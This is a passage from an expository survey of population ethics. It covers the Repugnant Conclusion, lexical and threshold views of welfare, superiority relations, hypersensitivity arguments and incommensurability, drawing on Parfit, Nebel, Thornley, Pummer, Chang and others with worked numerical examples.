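Nebel also uses the oysters to work out why the Repugnant Conclusion seems wrong. For any number of very long oyster-like lives, some larger number of very short ones would be better. Most people who think that numbers matter at all can accept this, although it trades the quality of each life for the number of lives just as the Repugnant Conclusion does. So they can't be objecting to the trade itself. They seem to object to the loss of the richer goods, which oysters never had.

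### Where the loss begins

The philosopher James Griffin applied this idea to populations in his 1986 book *Well-Being*. Jensen (2007) explains in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion* that Griffin distinguished "trumping", where any amount of one good outranks any amount of another, from "discontinuity", where enough of the first outranks any amount of the second. Griffin found discontinuity more plausible. In a note, he suggested stopping the slide towards the Repugnant Conclusion at the point where people lose the capacity to appreciate beauty, to love deeply and to accomplish anything beyond staying alive. People below that point may still enjoy "kicks of kitsch", which are worth having, but no quantity of these makes up for losing the ability to appreciate beauty.

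Parfit's 1986 proposal, perfectionism, stops the sequence much earlier. On this view, a change is for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even if it greatly benefits the people affected. Parfit imagines a series of changes in which the world loses Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, then Verona. Near the end, the best thing left is a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and nobody could plausibly refuse the worst-off great benefits just to keep it. So the perfectionist must refuse the first change. If the first step of the standard sequence removed Mozart's music from the world, the first population would be the stopping point, even though everyone after the step would still have an excellent life and could listen to more Haydn.

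In one version of the case, everyone in the enormous population has one of the best experiences once, and the rest of their lives is muzak and potatoes. Parfit finds the claim that this population is better than ten billion excellent lives less repugnant, but still hard to believe. This suggests that the disappearance of the best things explains only part of his reaction.

Parfit admitted that perfectionism sometimes seemed "crazy" to him, but he did not find it "morally monstrous", as he thought it would be to care most about the best-off people. He worried that perfectionism might rank preserving great art above relieving great suffering, and set this aside by supposing that nobody in the populations suffers greatly. But then a perfectionist has to explain why Mozart matters more than any benefit to people who are not suffering, yet less than relieving the suffering of people who are. Parfit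 also worried that a fairly smooth series of composers connects Mozart to muzak.

Griffin and Parfit disagree about more than the point at which the trade stops being worthwhile. As Nebel notes, perfectionists can admit that the larger population has far more welfare and still say that it is worse. On Griffin's view, the larger population doesn't have more welfare, because the welfare in mediocre lives, however many there are, never adds up to the welfare in excellent lives. His view is therefore compatible with the total view, as long as we don't represent welfare with a single number.

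### Welfare as a pair of numbers

Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, reached the same idea by way of an impossibility proof. It begins with a large number of the best possible lives, at level 100, and assumes that:

- they are better than any number of lives very close to zero
- some number of lives slightly below 100 would be better than them
- if enough lives at some level would be better than them, enough lives slightly below that level would at least have positive value
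- if they are better than any number of lives at some level, then no number of lives at that level has positive value

Suppose enough lives at level 60 would be better than the best lives. By the third assumption, enough lives slightly below 60 have positive value, so by the fourth, some number of those would also be better than the best lives. Repeating this reasoning at each lower level eventually contradicts the first assumption.

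The fourth assumption is the weak point because it depends on the claim that adding barely good lives to a large, excellent population makes the world worse. As Thomas notes, most people in the debate reject that claim. Kitcher's more lasting contribution is to ask whether the quality of lives has the Archimedean property, meaning that enough small amounts always exceed a large one, as they do with ordinary numbers and Parfit's drops of milk. Kitcher suggests that assuming it does may be the mistake, and proposes representing a life with several numbers instead of one.

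The simplest version gives each life two numbers, one for important goods and one for trivial goods. Important goods might include friendship, knowledge and virtue, and trivial goods might be mild sensory pleasures. Suppose an excellent life is (10, 10) and a mediocre one is (0, 1). We add each number separately across a population, so three excellent lives and five mediocre ones come to (30, 35). The population with more important goods is better, and trivial goods only break ties, so (30, 35) is better than (29, 1,000,000). Philosophers call this a lexical ranking because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. Mediocre lives add up to zero important goods, so no number of them is better than even one excellent life.

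Suppose that, in the standard sequence, lives above level 20 contain some important goods and lives below it contain none. The levels still rank lives, but we can no longer add them up. Each step multiplies the population by ten, so the first 31 steps are improvements as long as each person keeps more than a tenth of their important goods at each step. The thirty-second step replaces 10^41 people who have some important goods with 10^42 who have none, and no increase in numbers could make up for this. The remaining 58 steps are improvements, since the total of trivial goods keeps growing, but even the last population is worse than the first. This is the cliff that some philosophers expect in the sequence. Unlike a critical level of 20, this view doesn't imply the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding people at level 19 still makes the world better.

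The ranking treats bad lives the same way. If a horrible life is (−10, −10) and a life that is almost worth living is (0, −1), no number of the milder lives is worse than one horrible life. This avoids the negative Repugnant Conclusion without moving the zero point. Mulgan showed that moving the zero point cannot avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and its negative version.

Lexical views escape Arrhenius's six impossibility theorems because they can deny Small Steps and Inequality Aversion. Thomas shows that four of the theorems assume the first and the other two assume the second. Thornley notes that lexical views do not escape some other impossibility theorems.

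### Why "enough" becomes "any"

The simple ranking is extreme, since it makes one excellent life better than 10^100 mediocre ones. It resembles Cardinal Newman's view, which Parfit mentions, that extreme agony for all mankind would be less bad than one venial sin. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this relation strong superiority and distinguish it from a weaker one:

- **Strong superiority:** any number of one kind of life is better than any number of another.
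- **Weak superiority:** some number of one kind of life is better than any number of another.

Strong and weak superiority correspond to Griffin's trumping and discontinuity. Most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion would probably accept only weak superiority. They would say that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, but not that a single excellent life is.

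Jensen proves that nobody can hold this combination if "better than" is transitive, complete and separable. The proof is easiest to follow with Nebel's numbers:

1. Suppose that one excellent life is not better than a million mediocre ones. By completeness, the million mediocre lives are at least as good as the excellent one.
2. Add a million mediocre lives to both sides. By separability, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life plus a million mediocre ones.
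3. Go back to the first comparison and add one excellent life to both sides instead. One excellent life plus a million mediocre ones is at least as good as two excellent lives.
4. By transitivity, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as two excellent lives.
5. Repeating the argument shows that three million are at least as good as three, and eventually that 10^16 mediocre lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent ones.

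The last line contradicts the claim that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones. Replacing a million with any other number leads to the same contradiction. So weak superiority implies strong superiority unless we give up one of the three assumptions.

If we give up separability, we are back to a ceiling on the value of a mediocre population. Jensen shows that if ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, but a single excellent life isn't, this value must keep rising with the population without passing a fixed limit. Weak superiority is then a poor guide to quality. One kind of life could even be weakly superior to a better kind, if the total value of the better lives had a lower ceiling.

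Nebel gives up completeness instead. This blocks the first step of the proof, because one excellent life might be neither better than a million mediocre lives, nor worse, nor equally good. But even without completeness, if a million mediocre lives were better than one excellent life, the same additions would show that 10^16 mediocre lives are better than ten billion excellent ones. To deny this, Nebel must accept that no number of mediocre lives is better than even one excellent life, so weak noninferiority implies strong noninferiority.

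Nebel thinks this is much easier to accept than strong superiority, because "not worse" leaves us free to choose either way. Suppose we can either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or cure the mild headaches of a great many people. If any amount of agony were worse than any number of headaches, curing the headaches would be wrong. Nebel thinks that with enough headaches we may do either, but if we could spare the prisoner a year of torture, we ought to do that. Similarly, if a friend has only a few days to live, it may be permissible to put her in a machine that gives her mild pleasure for an enormous number of years, but it would be wrong if she could otherwise have several more decades of good life in the real world.

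Surprisingly, the view still implies that we are never required to choose any number of mediocre lives over one excellent life. Some people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion will think this protects excellence too much.

### The lexical-threshold view

Nebel's positive proposal sets two thresholds, Δ for important goods and δ for trivial ones. Population X is at least as good as population Y if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

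- X has more important goods than Y, by more than Δ.
- X has at least as many important goods as Y and at least as many trivial goods.
- X has more important goods and fewer trivial goods than Y, and its gain in important goods divided by its loss in trivial goods is greater than Δ/δ.

Suppose that Δ is 1,000 and δ is 100,000, so Δ/δ is 0.01. Smaller gains in important goods then have an exchange rate, with each unit making up for any loss of less than 100 trivial units. One excellent life, at (10, 10), has ten more important units than any number of mediocre lives, and those ten units make up for any loss of less than 1,000 trivial units. The excellent life also has ten trivial units, so it is better than up to 1,009 mediocre lives. If there are 1,010 or more mediocre lives, neither population is better and they are not equally good.

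| Excellent lives | Total | Mediocre lives they are better than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 10) | up to 1,009 |
| 10 | (100, 100) | up to 10,099 |
| 100 | (1,000, 1,000) | up to 100,999 |
| 101 | (1,010, 1,010) | any number |

Excellent lives are therefore weakly but not strongly superior to mediocre ones. With Δ as the only threshold, one excellent life would be better than ten mediocre lives but incommensurable with eleven, because the eleven would contain one more trivial unit than the excellent life and nothing could make up for the difference. The second threshold solves this problem.

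The last two rows of the table are harder to accept. A hundred excellent lives are better than at most about a hundred thousand mediocre ones, but adding one more makes them better than any number, although that life by itself is better than only 1,009. Nebel can reply that the thresholds are vague, so we shouldn't expect a sharp jump at 101. But the limit still has to disappear over some range around 101, and it isn't clear why it should.

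The verdict on the Repugnant Conclusion still holds. Ten billion excellent lives have 100 billion important units, so they are better than any number of mediocre lives. If Δ were a trillion, they would be merely incommensurable with a large enough number of mediocre lives, but no number of mediocre lives would be better.

The thresholds also apply to suffering. Jensen objects that if important goods and bads always come first, a world with one person who suffers badly is worse than an empty one, however many mediocre lives it also contains. On the worked thresholds, one horrible life no longer has this effect, but 101 do. Some people would accept that no number of dull but pleasant lives makes up for 101 lives of torment, but others will find this as hard to believe as the conclusions it replaces.

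### Small chances of great goods

In a 2010 paper, Huemer argued that views of this kind have trouble with risk. Nebel adapts Huemer's example, in which we choose between two charities. One is certain to give anti-itch ointment or lollipops to a huge number of people. The other might train an artistic genius or free some enslaved children, or it might achieve nothing. How likely must the second charity be to succeed before we ought to choose it, however many people the first would help?

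Huemer considers three answers to how likely an important good must be for it to take priority over lesser goods. If any chance is enough, we should give everything to long shots. If only certainty is enough, the priority of important goods never affects a real decision, because we are never certain. If there is a cut-off in between, two important charities might each have a chance just below it, while giving to both would produce a chance above it. Then we shouldn't give to the first and shouldn't give to the second, but should give to both.

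Nebel replies by applying the two thresholds to expected amounts, where an expected amount is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability. Suppose the important charity has some chance of producing 2,000 important units, and the trivial one gives one trivial unit to each person it helps. If the chance is above a half, the expected gain is more than 1,000 important units, so we ought to choose the important charity however many people the trivial one would help. If the chance is 1%, the expected gain is 20 important units. The important charity is then better if the trivial one would help fewer than 2,000 people, and otherwise we may choose either.

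Now suppose that two important charities each have a 40% chance. Each has an expected gain of 800, so together they have 1,600. If the trivial charity would help enough people, we needn't prefer either important charity to it, but giving to both is better than giving everything to the trivial one. Nebel doesn't find this absurd. If you promise a parent that you will give both of their children a cookie, and then you eat one of the two cookies, you have already broken your promise, and eating the second may not be a further wrong. In fact, the result seems milder than this. If we can split our money, giving half to one important charity and half to the trivial one is not worse than giving to both important charities, because separability lets us ignore the charity that gets money either way. The only option ruled out is giving everything to the trivial charity.

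The drawback is that choosing a long shot at an important good is never wrong, however small the chance and however many people the trivial charity would help. Nebel answers that tiny probabilities cause trouble for everyone who multiplies value by probability. Suppose a demon will either torture 10^301 people for their entire lives, or toss a coin until it lands heads, up to some maximum number of tosses, doubling the number of victims with each toss. Unless the coin lands tails about a thousand times in a row, the coin toss harms fewer people. But if the maximum is high enough, its expected number of victims is larger, so under standard decision theory the certain torture is the better choice. Treating tiny probabilities as zero would solve both problems, though Nebel does not claim to know the right solution.

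Thomas argues more directly against the view Parfit defended in 2016, on which the value of extra barely good lives never diminishes, yet many excellent lives are better than any number of them. Let A be a world of excellent lives and Z a much larger world of barely good ones. Compare the certainty of ten times as many barely good lives as in Z with a gamble that gives a tiny chance of A and otherwise produces Z. If the chance of A is small enough, the gamble seems worse. This limits how much better A can be than Z. If A is at most, say, a million times as far above Z as the tenfold population is, and extra lives never lose value, some vastly larger population of barely good lives must be better than A.

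The lexical-threshold view avoids this conclusion by denying that the gamble is ever worse, since the gamble always has some expected important goods and the certain population has none. With the worked figures, any chance above one in a hundred million of getting ten billion excellent lives makes the gamble better, however many mediocre lives we give up. Even at a chance of one in a trillion trillions, the gamble is not worse. This is hard to believe, and the comparison with the demon only partly helps, because someone who rejects long shots in both cases is consistent.

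### Great goods in lives barely worth living

The view assumes that lives barely worth living contain no important goods. This is plausible for oysters and for people with only muzak and potatoes. But Hedden points out that other lives barely worth living can be full of great things. A very short life might have a hundredth of the goods of an excellent one, or (0.1, 0.1). Ten billion excellent lives are then worse than any number of these short lives above a trillion, as the total view also implies.

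Excellent lives with constant background pain cause more trouble for the view. Suppose the pain counts as trivial and brings a life down to (10, −900), which is barely worth living. Ten billion and 101 of these lives have 1,010 more important units than ten billion excellent lives, so the view ranks them higher. Adding 101 people would then make up for everyone else's life falling from excellent to barely worth living. To avoid this, the view has to count such pain as an important bad. Hedden thinks that distinguishing higher from lower bads would help, since excellent lives might contain none of the higher ones. But if higher bads only subtract from important goods, each life with pain might still have a small positive balance, and enough of these lives would have a higher total than the excellent ones.

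The distinction doesn't help with roller-coaster lives or with wonderful lives that end badly. Hedden explains that we can bring these lives as close to zero as we like by lengthening the bad periods. People never lose all their higher goods, and no new kind of bad appears, so the sequence never crosses a threshold.

One response is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion for roller-coaster lives, whose ecstasies and agonies almost cancel out, and reject it only for drab ones. Hedden suspects that few would want this. Campbell also argues that anyone who accepts the conclusion for roller-coaster lives must accept it for drab ones, because some drab lives near zero are better than roller-coaster ones. Defenders of the lexical-threshold view can reject that premise, since on their view no drab life is better than a life with a positive balance of important goods. But they must then accept that a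 roller-coaster life is never worse than a pleasant, painless one, even if the pleasant one lasts for a billion years.

Another response is to separate great lives from merely good ones by how far their goods outweigh their bads. This would cover every case. But Hedden finds a difference in kind between lives above and below some overall balance much less intuitive than one between Mozart and muzak.

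A similar problem arises even without suffering if important goods can come in tiny amounts. A hundred trillion people with a thousandth of an important unit each have the same total of important goods as ten billion people with ten units each, and a larger total of trivial goods. Jensen makes this objection to Griffin, who thinks trading quality for numbers stops being worthwhile only when people's higher capacities have all disappeared. People who barely realise one important value have not reached that point, so for any number of excellent lives, some much larger number of these lives would be better, which Jensen also finds rather repugnant.

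Thomas replies that the numbers are only labels. If important goods come in whole units, infinitely many levels lie between a life at (0, 0) and one at (1, 0), so a life with one unit can be as good as we like. This shows that the view is consistent, but not which goods work this way.

Nebel suggests that some important goods might be all or nothing, as when we care mainly about whether a life is meaningful or autonomous at all. But if every autonomous life counts as one important unit, any population with 1,001 more autonomous people is better, however much less happy everyone is. Numbers then matter far more than they do on the total view, which requires a much larger population to make up for a great fall in welfare.

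The other possibility is that the important good is a combination. Griffin thought that a life with good relationships, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, an appreciation of beauty and a chance to accomplish something would be better than any length of simple pleasure. If a life needs all of these to have any important goods, even the worst life that has them is quite good, and it is not repugnant that enough such lives could be better than a smaller number of richer ones. Nebel grants that the view depends on what makes life worth living, and that hedonists who give no pleasure this kind of priority cannot use it. This is the most promising version, but it puts the line high. People who have love, understanding and accomplishment but no feeling for beauty fall just below it, and the view implies that enough lives just above the line are better than any number of lives like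 theirs.

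## Must a threshold give enormous weight to a tiny difference?

Suppose someone with an excellent life spends 10,000 hours, or 36 million seconds, talking with people they love. We could take those seconds away one at a time, then do the same with everything else that makes the life excellent, until only muzak and potatoes remained. This would produce a very long but finite chain of lives, each differing from the next by at most a second. Critics of thresholds argue that if enough excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, then somewhere in this chain enough lives of one kind must be better than any number of the next kind, although hardly anyone could tell the two apart.

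### The neighbouring lives

In *Millian Superiorities* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz examined whether a series of small losses can end in something dramatically worse without an abrupt break on the way. Thornley's proof for populations uses only transitivity and a finite chain of lives, from a wonderful life to one barely worth living. Each life might differ from the one before only in containing one more second of pain.

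1. Suppose that the chain contains no break. This means that for every pair of neighbours, and any number of the better lives, some number of the slightly worse lives would be better.
2. Then ten billion lives of the first kind are worse than some number of the second kind, which are worse than some number of the third kind, and so on to the end of the chain.
3. By transitivity, ten billion wonderful lives are worse than some number of lives barely worth living. The same reasoning works for any other number of wonderful lives.
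4. So anyone who thinks that enough wonderful lives would not be worse than a population of lives barely worth living, whatever its size, must accept that the chain contains a break. Somewhere in it, some number of lives is not worse than any number of lives with one more second of pain.

The result gets stronger if we add completeness or separability.

| Added assumption | What must be true of two neighbouring lives somewhere in the chain |
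|---|---|
| Neither | Some number of the better lives is not worse than any number of the others |
| Completeness | Some number of the better lives is better than any number of the others |
| Separability | Even one of the better lives is not worse than any number of the others |
| Both | Even one of the better lives is better than any number of the others |

Separability has this effect because it makes weak noninferiority imply strong noninferiority. So someone who accepts every assumption has to say that a population of one person is better than a population of 10^100 people whose lives are the same except that each contains an extra second of pain.

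The proof also works for bad lives. Suppose we start with an awful life and add one second of pleasure at a time until it is almost worth living. Anyone who accepts every assumption and rejects the negative Repugnant Conclusion must say that, at some point in this sequence, one person living a bad life is worse than any number of people living the same life with one more second of pleasure.

### How large is the break?

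Without separability, the break can be fairly mild. Suppose each kind of life has its own ceiling on total value, and the value of *n* lives is that ceiling multiplied by *n* / (*n* + 1).

| Kind of life | Value of one | Value of two | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Good | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Mediocre | 4 | 5.3 | 8 |

One excellent life, worth 10, is better than any number of mediocre lives, whose total value never reaches 8. But six good lives are better than one excellent life (10.3 against 10), and four mediocre lives are better than one good life (6.4 against 6). Strong superiority therefore holds between the ends of the chain but not between any neighbours, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved possible. Only weak superiority holds between neighbours here. For example, two excellent lives are better than any number of good ones.

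The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses this result to answer a sequence argument about pain. Even if enough of a slightly milder pain can always outweigh a single instance of a given pain, it doesn't follow that enough of the mildest pain can outweigh the worst. For that to follow, enough of the milder pain would have to outweigh any amount of the given pain.

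In the example, superiority doesn't require a huge difference in value. An excellent life is worth 10 and a good one 6, but two excellent lives are better than any number of good ones because each additional good life adds less than the one before. *Value Superiority*, a 2015 handbook chapter by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, presents a similar choice, since one of its results could show either that no good is superior to another in these ways or that superiority doesn't require a radical difference in value.

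People who accept separability can't use this explanation, because on their view an extra life adds as much value to a huge population as to a small one. If one life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, the gap in value between it and one of those lives must be larger than the total value that any number of them would add. Weakening separability a little wouldn't help, because according to the discussion note *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, a weaker principle of the same kind is enough for the collapse.

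### Can one second make a large difference to a life?

Thomas, Nebel and Carlson reply that a tiny difference in the facts can make a large difference in value. If love is an important good, losing the last of it is a great loss, even if only a second of it remained. On this view, the neighbours on either side of the threshold are almost identical in their facts, but one is more than slightly worse than the other.

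How plausible a threshold is depends on where it falls. Suppose each second of conversation with a loved one counts separately as an important good. Then enough extra people can make up for the loss of any second except the last, and one life with a single second of conversation is better than any number of otherwise identical lives with none. That is hard to accept, because one second of conversation doesn't give a life the depth that a life of muzak and potatoes lacks.

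Suppose instead that the important good is Griffin's combination, which includes close relationships. The break then comes earlier, perhaps when a person goes from 3 million seconds with loved ones to 2,999,999. Time with loved ones is clearly worth having, but the person seems to have lost hardly any of it. So we have to choose between a break that seems to involve something trivial and one that seems to involve almost no loss.

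Thornley objects that the reply only hides the difficulty. Even if we agree that important goods run out somewhere in the chain, and that lives without them are much worse, we still have to believe that a second of pain could make those goods run out. Nebel softens the result by giving up completeness, so that one life is merely not worse than any number of its neighbours. But it still follows that no number of people who endure that second would be better than one person who is spared it.

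### Dagher's two replies

Dagher accepts that the threshold has strange consequences and tries to make them easier to believe. He says his view implies that it is worse for ten billion people to suffer pain of a certain intensity than for 50 trillion times as many people to suffer pain 99.999999999% as intense. He calls this "pretty nuts".

One of his replies is that numbers become less able to compensate for milder pain. Moving down from torture, the pain gets milder at each step and more sufferers are needed to make up for it, until eventually no increase is enough. But each increase only has to make up for the latest small reduction in pain, since the earlier increases already made up for the earlier ones. So this reply depends on a ceiling like the one Dagher puts on pinpricks.

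A moderate ceiling doesn't support Dagher's own figures. Under the formula that put the standard sequence's stopping point at a trillion people, ten billion people are so far below the ceiling that adding enough people can make up for any reduction of less than a half. A reduction of one part in a hundred billion, as in his example, becomes impossible to make up for only at about 10^21 people. For that to be true at ten billion people, we would have to lower the constant in the formula from ten billion to a tenth of a person, and a single sufferer would then account for 91% of all the badness that numbers could contribute.

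Dagher's other reply, that we underrate a small loss suffered by a huge population, doesn't explain the example either. The reductions for the ten billion people add up to only a tenth of one person's pain, while the alternative adds about 5 × 10^23 people whose pain is almost as intense.

### Lowering one person at a time

Theron Pummer's *Sorites on What Matters* (2022) gives a more general account of what seems wrong with such breaks than Pummer's earlier paper on chains of pains. Pummer calls it hypersensitivity when a slight difference of one sort makes a radical difference of another. For example, it would be hypersensitive if someone deserved hell instead of heaven because of one more mild obscenity.

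Many sharp cut-offs depend on more than a slight difference. Being a day younger than 18 can stop someone from voting, but only because of a law, which is not itself a slight difference. A feather on a balanced scale can topple a row of dominoes, but it does so by causing many other changes. A second of looking away from the road can matter enormously to a driver for the same reason. In the proof, neighbouring lives differ only slightly, and by stipulation nothing else changes.

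Pummer argues that rejecting the trading principle leads to hypersensitivity. Suppose that lives above level 20 contain important goods and lives below it don't, and compare these populations:

- ten billion people just above level 20
- 10^20 people just above level 20
- 10^20 people just below level 20

If having radically more people at the same good level is radically better, then the 10^20 people just above the line are radically better than the ten billion. But on a lexical view, the 10^20 people just below the line are not better than the ten billion at all. So a slight difference in quality of life seems to cancel a radical improvement.

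A critic could point out that 10^20 slight losses may add up to a large one, as Parfit's drops of milk do. Pummer accepts this and changes the argument so that only one person loses at a time. The new version starts with ten billion people just above the line. Each round lowers one of them to just below it and adds as many people as you like at that level, until nobody is left above the line. If every round is an improvement, transitivity implies that some number of people just below the line is better than the original ten billion.

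Opponents of the trading principle must therefore say that in at least one round, no number of additional good lives can make up for a slight loss to one person. Given separability, the same is true in every round, because we can ignore people whose lives don't change. Opponents can't reply that we underrate losses spread over a huge population, since only one person loses anything in each round.

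A ceiling handles this problem better. In the worked example, a trillion people at level 90.25 have a value of 89.4. If one of them is lowered to 85.7, adding people at 85.7 can't make up for it, because on that formula the added people would lower the value further. But the one person's loss isn't enormously important. Even a million times as many people at 90.25 would raise the value only to about 90.25, so the view denies that radically larger populations are always radically better.

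Pummer suggests that people who doubt this assumption about good lives should consider bad ones. Like Parfit, he thinks the assumption is much harder to deny for bad lives.

Words like "slight" and "radical" are vague, so Pummer also gives a definition that avoids them. A view has some hypersensitivity if, on that view, one change of a certain kind makes at least as much difference to the value of the world as any number of changes of another kind that are no smaller. Suppose each step in the chain lowers a person's quality of life by 0.001, and the lowest life in the chain is at level 1. Adding a person at even the lowest level is then a change a thousand times larger than lowering someone by one step. If no number of such additions can make up for lowering one person by one step, the view is hypersensitive, and finer steps make the mismatch greater.

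A lexical theorist can object that welfare isn't a single number, so crossing the threshold isn't a change of 0.001. Pummer thinks the argument would also work with factual differences, such as slight differences in how long a pleasure lasts, though he does not prove this. If he is right, the objector would still have to say that one second of pleasure makes a large difference to how good a life is.

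### Where good lives turn bad

Perhaps opponents of thresholds can't object to them, because their own views contain a break of the same kind. Thornley argues that this is true of the total view and of other views on which enough good lives can be better than any population. The argument starts from two modest claims, that adding some possible life would make a population better and that adding a different one would make a population worse. Given separability, any number of the good lives is better than an empty world, which is better than any number of the bad ones. By transitivity, even one good life is better than any number of bad lives.

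A long life whose intense highs just outweigh its intense lows can be made bad overall by adding one second of pain at a time. The proof about neighbouring lives also applies to this chain of lives. If the ranking is complete, the chain must contain two lives that differ by a single second of pain, such that one person with the better life is better than any number of people with the worse one. Most of the extra seconds have no such effect, but one of them turns a good life into a neutral or bad one.

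Nebel makes the same point with a nanosecond of mild pleasure. He thinks the problem comes from the vagueness of "worth living" rather than from how the total view adds up welfare, and that defenders of a lexical view should be able to give the same explanation.

The obvious answer is that lives past the line are not good, which explains why adding more of them never helps. Thornley replies that this again obscures the difficulty, because it still seems absurd that one second could turn a long, turbulent life from good to bad. Both sides can therefore describe their line as a change in the kind of life, but both must draw it between two nearly identical lives.

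But the parallel isn't exact. Suppose that on the total view each second of pain lowers a life by 0.002, and that one such second takes someone from 0.001 to −0.001. That second does no more harm than any other, and adding one person at 0.003 would more than make up for it. One person at 0.001 is better than any number at −0.001 only because each extra person at −0.001 makes things worse. On the lexical view with a line at level 20, each extra person just below the line makes the world better by the same amount, yet no number of them can make up for one person falling below it.

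Pummer's definition shows this difference. On the total view, adding one person at level 1 makes up for a loss of 0.001 to someone else wherever on the scale the loss occurs, so the view isn't hypersensitive at zero or anywhere else. It does imply, as Mulgan's argument about the zero point showed, that a slight loss to everyone near zero can have a huge effect. But if 10^100 people each have one more second of pain, that adds about 3 × 10^92 years of pain, so the large total effect isn't surprising.

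Thornley's argument does refute the general principle that no life can be better than any number of lives almost exactly like it, a principle that makes the objection to thresholds tempting. Nearly everyone who thinks that some lives are good and others bad must reject this principle or give up completeness, so critics of thresholds have to restrict it to pairs of good lives. The restriction isn't arbitrary, because adding good lives is supposed to improve the world and adding bad ones isn't. Lexical views also still have more to explain than the total view, because both need a line between good and bad lives, but lexical views need another between excellent and mediocre lives.

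## Could neighbouring populations be neither better nor worse than each other?

If enough excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, a sequence from the first to the second that lowers quality of life slightly at each step must contain a break. The break is milder if we give up completeness, the assumption that any two populations are either equally good or one is better. The lives before the break then only have to not be worse than the lives after it. Parfit found the sequence argument hard to resist only if every comparison between populations has a precise answer.

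### Comparisons with no exact answer

Suppose you could become a fairly successful writer or a doctor, and neither life seems better for you than the other. If the two lives were equally good, the slightest improvement to one would make it the better life. But if your books sold a few more copies, the writer's life would improve and probably still not be better than the doctor's, so the two lives can't have been equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang applies it to parts of New York, where one more coffee bar would make the Upper West Side a better place to live without making it better than Soho.

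Things that pass this test can be compared. Parfit borrows from Chang the question of whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, so we can compare composers with scientists, even if doing so can sound meaningless. The comparison between Bach and Einstein has no exact answer.

A doctor's life can be neither better nor worse than a fairly successful writer's, and also neither better nor worse than a slightly more successful writer's, even though the more successful writer has a better life than the other writer. So "neither better nor worse than" is not transitive, though "better than" is. Likewise, each population in the standard sequence could be neither better nor worse than the one before it, and the population of 10^100 people at level 0.99 could still be worse than the population of ten billion at level 100.

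One such step is not enough for the first population to be better than the last. Handfield (2013) proposed in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* that some of the options in Temkin's sequences are incommensurable, and Chang sets out Handfield's proof that this must happen at least twice. Suppose that every step in the standard sequence is an improvement except the one from level 51.3 to 48.8, where neither population is better. The population at 51.3 is then better than the first, and the last is better than the population at 48.8. If the first is also better than the last, transitivity implies that the population at 51.3 is better than the one at 48.8, which contradicts the assumption. Someone who only wants to deny that the last population is better than the first needs just one such step.

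### Imprecise equality and parity

Parfit calls two things imprecisely equally good when neither is better than the other, but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. He does not think this imprecision comes from vague words or from our ignorance. A pain that lasts twice as long as another of the same intensity may be exactly twice as bad. But if two pains differ greatly in both length and intensity, there is no scale for comparing them exactly, even for someone who knew all the facts.

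Parfit applies this to imaginary people who stop developing at a certain age. He might admit that no number of the best adult lives is better than every number of the best lives of people who stop developing at 12. He might say the same when comparing 12 with 11, and so on down to age one. He could still hold that enough of the best adult lives are better than any number of lives as a baby, because A can be better than C even if A is not better than B and B is not better than C.

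In one passage, Parfit says that many neighbouring populations in a sequence would be imprecisely equally good. In another, he says that all of them would be, so no gain in numbers outweighs a slight loss of quality. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) point out in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* that the second claim is radical. It implies that taking one second of pleasure from each excellent life while adding millions more such lives would not improve the world. The claim is also stronger than Parfit needs to avoid the repugnant conclusion, since two incommensurable steps can be enough.

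Chang proposes parity instead. Two things can be on a par, a fourth relation as basic as better, worse and equally good. Parfit kept the usual three relations and added imprecise versions of them, for cases where no unit measures the values being compared. Chang thinks this difference matters, because if imprecise equality is a kind of equality, a large enough improvement to one thing should make it better than the other. We could then add people to each unranked population until it was better than its predecessor, and Parfit would again face a sudden drop somewhere in the sequence. Parfit's stronger claim, that no gain in numbers would be enough, rules this out, but he doesn't explain why it should be true.

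Chang also distinguishes parity from incomparability, where no relation holds at all. Let P be a large population of middle-class lives, Q a larger population of slightly worse lives, and P+ a population as large as Q with the same quality of life as P. P+ is better than P, so the two are comparable. Q differs from P+ only in having a slightly lower quality of life, and Chang thinks that so small a change in one respect can't make Q incomparable with P. So if neither P nor Q is better and they are not equally good, they must be on a par.

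Chang wants parity to work for sequences that Parfit's view doesn't cover, where enough people at the bottom would be better than the people at the top. In one example, a thousand people have upper-class lives. Each step adds one person and lowers everyone's quality of life slightly, until 1,050 people have lower-class lives. The result seems worse. But on the total view, adding 5% more people can only make up for a fall in welfare of less than 5%, so most of these steps wouldn't look like improvements. The example needs different numbers, and Chang invites readers to adjust them.

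### "Almost better"

If neighbouring populations are incommensurable, it is strange that so many people judge the larger one to be better. People who compare Einstein with Bach feel torn or disagree with each other, but hardly anyone who accepts the early steps feels torn about them. If people were making mistakes about incommensurable populations, we would also expect some of them to judge the smaller one to be better. Hájek and Rabinowicz say that Parfit's solution needs an explanation of why people mistakenly favour the larger one.

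Their explanation is that incommensurability comes in degrees. They start from the idea that one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it. Often there are several reasonable ways to weigh quality of life against numbers, and each gives a permissible ranking of populations. One population is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. If the permissible rankings differ on which is higher, the two are incommensurable. If nearly all of them put the same one higher, that population is "almost better".

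One example has four populations, each much larger than the last. People in the first spend their lives listening to Bach, in the second to Strauss, in the third to the saxophonist Kenny G, and in the fourth to the local army band. Three permissible rankings of these populations differ only in where muzak begins. On each ranking, more listeners can make up for slightly worse music or slightly worse muzak, but no number of listeners can make up for the fall from music to muzak.

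| Muzak begins with | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The army band | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| Kenny G | Strauss | Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
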